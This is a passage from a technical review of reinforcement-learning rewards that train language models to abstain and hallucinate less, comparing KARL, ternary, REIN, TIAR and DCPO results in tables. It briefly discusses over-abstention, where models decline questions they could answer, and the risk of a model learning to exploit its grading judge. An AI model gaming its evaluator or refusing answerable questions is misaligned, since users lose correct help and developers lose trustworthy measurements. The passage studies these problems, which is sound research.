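Whether this matters in practice depends on the task. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 3 was noticeably less accurate when trained on mathematics with RLCR than with plain GRPO. Damani and colleagues found an accuracy loss of less than a point. The accuracy gains Zhou and colleagues found with a region-based reward were also small.

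Region-based rewards also work without a number in the reply. A stated confidence would be out of place in a message to someone who has just lost their job, and many chatbot users would not know what to do with the figure. Stating confidence also takes extra computation. On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the binary reward, though leaving out the discussion of uncertainty reduced RLCR's average to 113. Developers can hide the number and use it only to decide whether to show the answer. Liu and colleagues instead have a second model turn it into phrases that express doubt, which adds another step.

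The two approaches can use the same measurements. Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies one reward to the tokens of the reasoning and answer and another to the tokens that state the confidence, so that lowering an inflated confidence doesn't also discourage good reasoning. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with the solve rate of its group. If six of ten answers are correct, the solve rate gives a steady target of 0.6, whereas individual results pull the confidence toward 1 six times and toward 0 four times.

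On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced Qwen 3's calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128. The solve rate can't entirely replace the individual results, because it sets the same target for right and wrong answers to a question. A region-based method that samples a group of answers during training already has both the solve rate and the individual results, so it could train a stated confidence without sampling more answers.

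## Whether hallucination falls without too much abstention

Any training method can reduce hallucination by making a model abstain more, so a fair comparison also has to count the correct answers the model no longer gives. Several studies report enough figures for this comparison, mostly for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and questions with short answers.

### KARL compared with other training methods

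*KARL* has the fullest comparison of a region-based reward with uniform ones. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. They tested the models on other questions from the same collection and on three unfamiliar sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). On these sets the models had to answer without reasoning first. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers against reference answers during both training and testing.

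Each cell below gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered wrongly. The model abstained on the rest.

| Model and questions | Untrained | R-Tuning | Binary | Ternary | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 24.8 / 18.4 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 55.4 / 8.7 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
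| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 27.9 / 6.5 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 | 10.3 / 1.9 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 9.3 / 3.3 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 | 35.4 / 4.5 | 64.2 / 35.8 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 | 22.7 / 2.1 | 60.7 / 39.3 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 |
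| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 88.0 / 11.1 | 52.6 / 2.4 | 87.6 / 12.4 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 |

Compared with the untrained models, KARL reduces wrong answers in all eight rows, and the share of correct answers never falls by more than 3.7 points. For Llama on Natural Questions, wrong answers fall from 55.3% to 16.7% while correct answers rise slightly.

The binary reward is a more demanding comparison because it shows how many questions the same model can learn to answer. With it, Llama answers 56.3% of Natural Questions correctly, 13.6 points more than with KARL. KARL therefore still loses many correct answers, but it also produces 27 points fewer wrong ones.

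The ternary reward produces fewer wrong answers than KARL in every row, but also fewer correct ones. Which method is better therefore depends on how much a wrong answer matters.

The researchers also tested whether training on factual questions harmed reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% with the ternary reward and to 62.5% with KARL. Both rewards slightly raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

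### How the choice of score changes the ranking

*KARL* ranks methods by the reliability measure given earlier. Because the shares of correct answers, abstentions (U) and wrong answers (F) add up to 1, its formula simplifies to:

reliability = 1 − F − U²

The penalty for a wrong answer is fixed, but the penalty for each additional abstention grows with the number of abstentions. The first few add almost no penalty. Once a model abstains on more than half the questions, one more abstention is penalized more than one more wrong answer.

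Reliability can therefore rise when a model replaces abstentions with false answers. With the ternary reward, Qwen abstains on 83% of the questions in Natural Questions and has a reliability of 26.0. If it gave false answers to 33% of the questions instead of abstaining on them, and nothing else changed, its reliability would rise to 36.9. The measure will so favour KARL over any method that abstains a lot, whether or not the abstentions were justified.

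A simpler score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Wei and colleagues call this truthfulness, though it is not the UALIGN measure of the same name. It treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a correct answer is good. More generally, a user can subtract L points for each wrong answer and ask at which value of L one method overtakes another:

break-even L = difference in correct answers ÷ difference in wrong answers

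For Llama on Natural Questions, KARL's rate of correct answers is 7.8 points higher than the ternary reward's, and its rate of wrong answers is 5.2 points higher, so the two score equally when L is 1.5. The last two columns of the next table give the values of L between which KARL beats both uniform rewards.

| Model and questions | Reliability, ternary | Reliability, KARL | Correct − wrong, ternary | Correct − wrong, KARL | KARL passes binary at L = | Ternary passes KARL at L = |
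|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 59.8 | 66.8 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 83.3 | 85.9 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 0.61 | 2.83 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 63.5 | 79.7 | 35.0 | 48.2 | 0.34 | 3.40 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 86.7 | 88.3 | 61.9 | 69.1 | 0.36 | 9.00 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 26.0 | 51.3 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 64.2 | 73.1 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 0.68 | 1.42 |
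| Qwen, BioASQ | 47.0 | 65.8 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 91.1 | 89.4 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 0.21 | 1.57 |

KARL has higher reliability than the ternary reward in seven of the eight rows. The paper's text says all eight, but its results show the ternary reward ahead for Qwen on ARC-Challenge. KARL also wins seven rows on correct minus wrong, losing only for Qwen on Natural Questions. For Qwen on BioASQ, KARL beats both alternatives only within a narrow range of penalties for wrong answers.

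Someone who wants an answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right is implicitly using L = 3. With L = 3, the ternary reward beats KARL in six of the eight rows. R-Tuning, which looks far too cautious by the reliability measure, beats both on three of Qwen's four sets.

Correct minus wrong is also the average ternary reward, so a model trained on that reward should score well. Surprisingly, KARL usually scores higher. On Natural Questions, the source of the training questions, each method wins once. KARL's advantage comes from the unfamiliar datasets, where it wins all six comparisons. On BioASQ, for example, Llama could answer 55.8% of the questions before training, but after training with the ternary reward it abstained on 57.0%. It seems to have learned to abstain on hard search questions and then did the same on questions it could answer.

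### Do labels improve the ternary reward?

Wei and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) found the ternary reward much less damaging. They trained the same two models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two require combining several facts. The models could reason before answering, and in half the experiments they also received documents from a search. The judge was again Llama 3.3 70B.

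With search results, the ternary reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% on average across the four sets and raised its correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, and its correct answers fell by one point. Without search, wrong answers fell about as steeply, but correct answers fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen.

The abstentions were also mostly appropriate. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, the Llama model abstained on 84.5% of the questions and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Models trained with ordinary supervision or the binary reward gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions in this subset.

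These experiments include the most direct test of adding knowledge labels to a reward. Wei and colleagues used the fixed labels described earlier, which were based on 256 sampled answers to each question. The table gives averages for Llama with search results.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Binary with fixed labels | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% | 11.7 |
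| Ternary | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |
| Ternary with fixed labels | 42.1% | 18.9% | 39.0% | 23.2 |

The labels improve results with the binary reward, which otherwise gives the model no reason to abstain. Adding them to the ternary reward lowers the score on all four question sets. The model abstains slightly more but gives as many wrong answers as before.

Wei and colleagues think the labels failed because they were fixed before training, while the model's knowledge kept changing. GRPO's arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose a question is labelled "unknown" and its group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions. The ternary reward already favours the abstentions, and dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantage with or without the label. The label makes a difference only if the model gets the question right, and then it penalises the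 correct answer. So under GRPO, fixed labels could not have improved on the ternary reward for questions the model still didn't know, and could only interfere when they were out of date.

KARL avoids this problem by recomputing its labels during training, so a correct answer always earns a positive reward. But the *KARL* experiments don't compare fixed and recomputed labels under the same reward, so they don't show how much recomputing helps. There is some evidence against recomputing, because without its two-stage schedule, KARL's reward scores slightly below the ternary reward on Natural Questions (22.0 versus 23.4, measured as correct minus wrong).

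### Why the ternary reward behaves so differently between studies

On Natural Questions, Llama trained with the ternary reward abstained on 53.6% of questions in the *KARL* experiments but 25.3% in Wei and colleagues' experiments without search. Qwen abstained on 83.0% and 51.5%, respectively. Taken alone, the *KARL* results would suggest that the reward makes models far too cautious, while Wei and colleagues' results would suggest that it works well.

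Part of the difference comes from the choice of test. Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, not on Natural Questions. On CRAG without search, their Llama model abstained on 45.0% of questions and their Qwen model on 66.4%. These rates are much closer to the KARL figures.

Another likely factor is how often the model was right before training. The ternary reward favours answering only when the model is more likely than not to be right, so a less accurate model should abstain more. The table lists results for the ternary reward from four studies, in order of initial accuracy. Each study's results are for the kind of question used in its training. The third column covers only the questions the model attempted.

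| Study and model | Questions | Accuracy of attempts before training | Abstained before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KARL*, Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 34% | 32.5% | 83.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | CRAG | 39% | 21.3% | 66.4% |
| *KARL*, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 41% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG | 47% | 15.4% | 45.0% |
| Medical exam study (below), Granite 3.3 2B | MedMCQA | 48% | 6.6% | 78.0% |
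| Wei and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG with search | 53% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | CRAG with search | 56% | 12.6% | 32.3% |
| Medical exam study (below), Qwen 3 4B | MedMCQA | 71% | 7.3% | 16.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 77% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 79% | 0% | 7.3% |

Models that started below 50% accuracy abstained on 45% to 83% of the questions, while models that started above it abstained on at most about a third. The reward is meant to produce some of this difference, since a less accurate model should abstain on more questions. But the pattern also fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model can collapse into abstention when its overall accuracy starts below the threshold.

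The two papers' set-ups differ in ways that would affect this starting point. Wei and colleagues let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the KARL researchers allowed 64 tokens and no reasoning. Training length may also matter, because the version of the CRAG training set that Pan and colleagues used has 656 questions, so a run on it makes far fewer updates than one on 19,200 questions. Neither paper tests these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

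#### Changing the reward for abstaining

The medical results in the table come from Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) on MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options and varied its reward, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The cells give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

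| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 (ternary) | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model abstained at a threshold of 0.25, as expected on a test where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Granite, whose attempts were right 48% of the time before training, kept answering at a threshold of 0.375 but mostly stopped at 0.5. Qwen started at 71% accuracy, above every threshold in the table, and never stopped answering as Granite did. In the CRAG experiments of Wei and colleagues, a similar change in the reward, from −0.5 to 0.5, raised abstention only from 15.4% to 33.7%. A developer therefore can't copy a reward from one model to another and expect the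 same amount of abstention.

For Qwen, the training achieved less than the fall in wrong answers suggests. Before training, when offered "I don't know", Qwen got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong, a difference of 38.1 points. No trained version had a larger difference. The most cautious one, at 37.7 points, is better only for a user who gives wrong answers slightly more weight than correct ones. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance.

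The result also depends on how often the model abstains before training. On a set of mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and never did after training with a reward of −0.25. GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model doesn't produce. When Jha and colleagues used supervised training before GRPO to teach the model to abstain on problems it had got wrong, the same reward led it to abstain 81.2% of the time.

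### Results on reasoning problems

Huang and colleagues compared REIN with the ternary reward on reasoning problems. They trained on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps) and ARC-Challenge. Programs could check the answers to all four, so no language model was needed as a judge. The table gives averages over the four sets. "No answer" includes a few responses that the checking program couldn't read.

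| Training | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen no answer | Llama correct | Llama wrong | Llama no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 35.1% | 0% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 62.2% | 24.3% | 13.6% | 67.4% | 24.1% | 8.6% |
| Ternary reward | 67.4% | 23.4% | 9.3% | 68.4% | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| REIN without the abstention reward | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 73.0% | 27.1% | 0% |
| REIN | 71.5% | 18.9% | 9.6% | 71.9% | 18.7% | 9.5% |

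On average, REIN gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the ternary reward, so it is better no matter how harmful a wrong answer is. KARL does not achieve both in any of its eight comparisons.

But REIN also teaches the model to check its draft answer, which, judging by the table, seems to account for the higher accuracy. The region-based part, which rewards abstaining when all 16 sampled answers fail, replaces wrong answers with abstentions while losing few correct ones. When Huang and colleagues added only this part to ordinary GRPO, using Qwen on GSM8K, wrong answers fell from 15.2% to 9.2%, and correct answers fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%. They did not combine draft-checking with a ternary reward, so their results don't show whether the region-based rule does better than a uniform one.

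The ternary baseline may also be weak. Without any of this training, the instruction-tuned release of Qwen gets 70.8% of the questions right, more than the model trained on the ternary reward. The published results for an untrained DeepSeek model are also identical, in all twelve figures, to those for untrained Llama, which looks like a copying error.

The paper's main measure, the "hallucination proxy", is the share of wrong drafts that the model rates as reliable, not a hallucination rate. On MATH-500, REIN reduces the proxy to 15.0% for Qwen, but the model still gives a wrong final answer to 32.6% of the problems.

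#### Checking whether each abstention was necessary

Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether REIN abstains too much. They drew 64 answers to each question and counted the question as beyond the model's ability if none was correct. On GSM8K, 82.6% of the model's abstentions were on questions beyond its ability, and it abstained on 71.3% of those questions. On MATH-500, the figures were 78.4% and 65.7%. So about one abstention in five was on a question the model could sometimes answer.

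These figures also show that most of the remaining hallucinations are on questions the model knows weakly. On MATH-500, they imply that about 21% of the problems were beyond the model, and that its wrong answers to these made up about 7% of all the problems. Its other wrong answers, about a quarter of all the problems, were on ones it could solve in at least one of 64 attempts. A low answering threshold should produce this pattern, because REIN does little to discourage answers to weakly known questions once a single success in 16 counts as evidence of ability.

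### TIAR on AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench is a broader test, with 31 subsets drawn from 20 datasets. It covers six reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the intent is unclear, context is missing, the facts may be out of date, the question has a false premise, or the matter is subjective. These questions don't mainly test the limits of one model's knowledge. For example, if a word problem leaves out a necessary number, no model can solve it.

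Pan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 on the 656 CRAG questions, all of which have reference answers. AbstentionBench therefore tests whether learning to abstain on hard factual questions carries over to questions that are unanswerable for other reasons.

For Llama, TIAR's higher F1 on 17 of the 31 subsets is weak evidence that it beats the ternary reward. If the two methods were equally good and there were no ties, TIAR would have the higher F1 on at least 17 subsets about 36% of the time by chance. Pan and colleagues write that TIAR has the best F1 in five of the six categories, but in their table of one dataset per category, it is first or tied for first in two categories with Llama and three with Qwen.

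| Category | Llama, ternary | Llama, TIAR | Qwen, ternary | Qwen, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 95.8 | 97.9 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 84.5 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Out-of-date facts | 74.7 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 78.9 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| False premise | 58.0 | 58.2 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| Subjective | 74.8 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

Most of the differences are smaller than 1.5 points, and the largest favours the ternary reward. Pan and colleagues ran each method once, for 20 training steps, because of the cost. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators 82.3% of the time in the benchmark's original validation. With so much grading error, these results are no evidence that TIAR's correction helps, though it doesn't seem to do much harm.

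### How much depends on the judge

A poor judge can do more damage than a poor reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule, the model trained with the ternary reward answered 3.6% of the CRAG questions, all wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Such rules often reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. The model's measured accuracy is then lower than its true accuracy, so training favors abstaining.

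A model trained and tested with the same judge may also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Wei and colleagues checked for this by marking the CRAG answers with two other judges, from Alibaba and Google. The ternary reward scored 37.2 with the original judge and 35.6 and 39.7 with the others, and it stayed well ahead of the comparison methods with all three. KARL's published results use only the original judge.

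Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out because each KARL setting has only one reported result. KARL's wins over the ternary reward are more believable where they are large and appear with both models, as on the unfamiliar question sets, than where the gap is two or three points.

### Larger models

Results for KARL, REIN and TIAR cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the ternary reward has also been tested on larger ones. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results on CRAG with search.

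| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 27.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.5% | 57.9% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

After training, every model answers 16% to 22% of the questions incorrectly. The larger models improve less because they made fewer errors to begin with. A region-based reward might also have less to add for them, but none of these studies tested this. The 70-billion-parameter result calls for some caution because that model is also the judge.

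A model that knows more doesn't necessarily abstain better. Pan and colleagues compared their Llama-based TIAR model with leading commercial models from late 2025 on a sample of AbstentionBench. On questions about facts that may be out of date, Google's Gemini 3 answered 81.8% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 52.3% for the TIAR model. But Gemini 3 abstained on only 19.6% of the questions where it should have, while the TIAR model abstained on 71.4%.

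### Longer answers

Most real requests need a longer answer than a name or a date, and a long answer can be partly right. A model can reduce errors in a long answer by leaving things out, without saying "I don't know". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a uniform reward on Qwen 3 4B and MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi.

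For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. For long ones, a language model split the response into claims and checked each against source documents. The response earned 1 point if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with deductions of up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and for giving too little information.

Wang and colleagues report the average number of claims per response and the share that are true. Multiplying the two gives the number of true claims in an average response, and the remaining claims are false. On LongFact and FactScore the model has to recall facts from memory, while FACTS Grounding supplies a document.

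| Model and test | True claims before | True claims after | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FactScore | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen, LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| MiMo, FactScore | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| MiMo, LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| MiMo, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

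On FactScore, where most of the original claims were false, the training was clearly worthwhile. Qwen gave more true claims than before, even though it declined about 30% of the questions. On LongFact, it lost six true claims and about two false ones. The training was worthwhile there only if a false claim does more than three times as much harm as a true one does good, or if the lost true claims were padding.

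The all-or-nothing reward encourages this brevity. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a response with five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, and one with ten claims has a 60% chance. Cutting ten claims to five therefore adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while the penalty for saying too little is at most 0.2, and 0.1 for a response with some extra detail.

A region-based reward for long answers would need to estimate what the model knows claim by claim, because one response may mix facts the model knows well with guesses. The KARL paper lists long answers as a limitation for a related reason. Its method recognises only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and a long response may not fit any of these.
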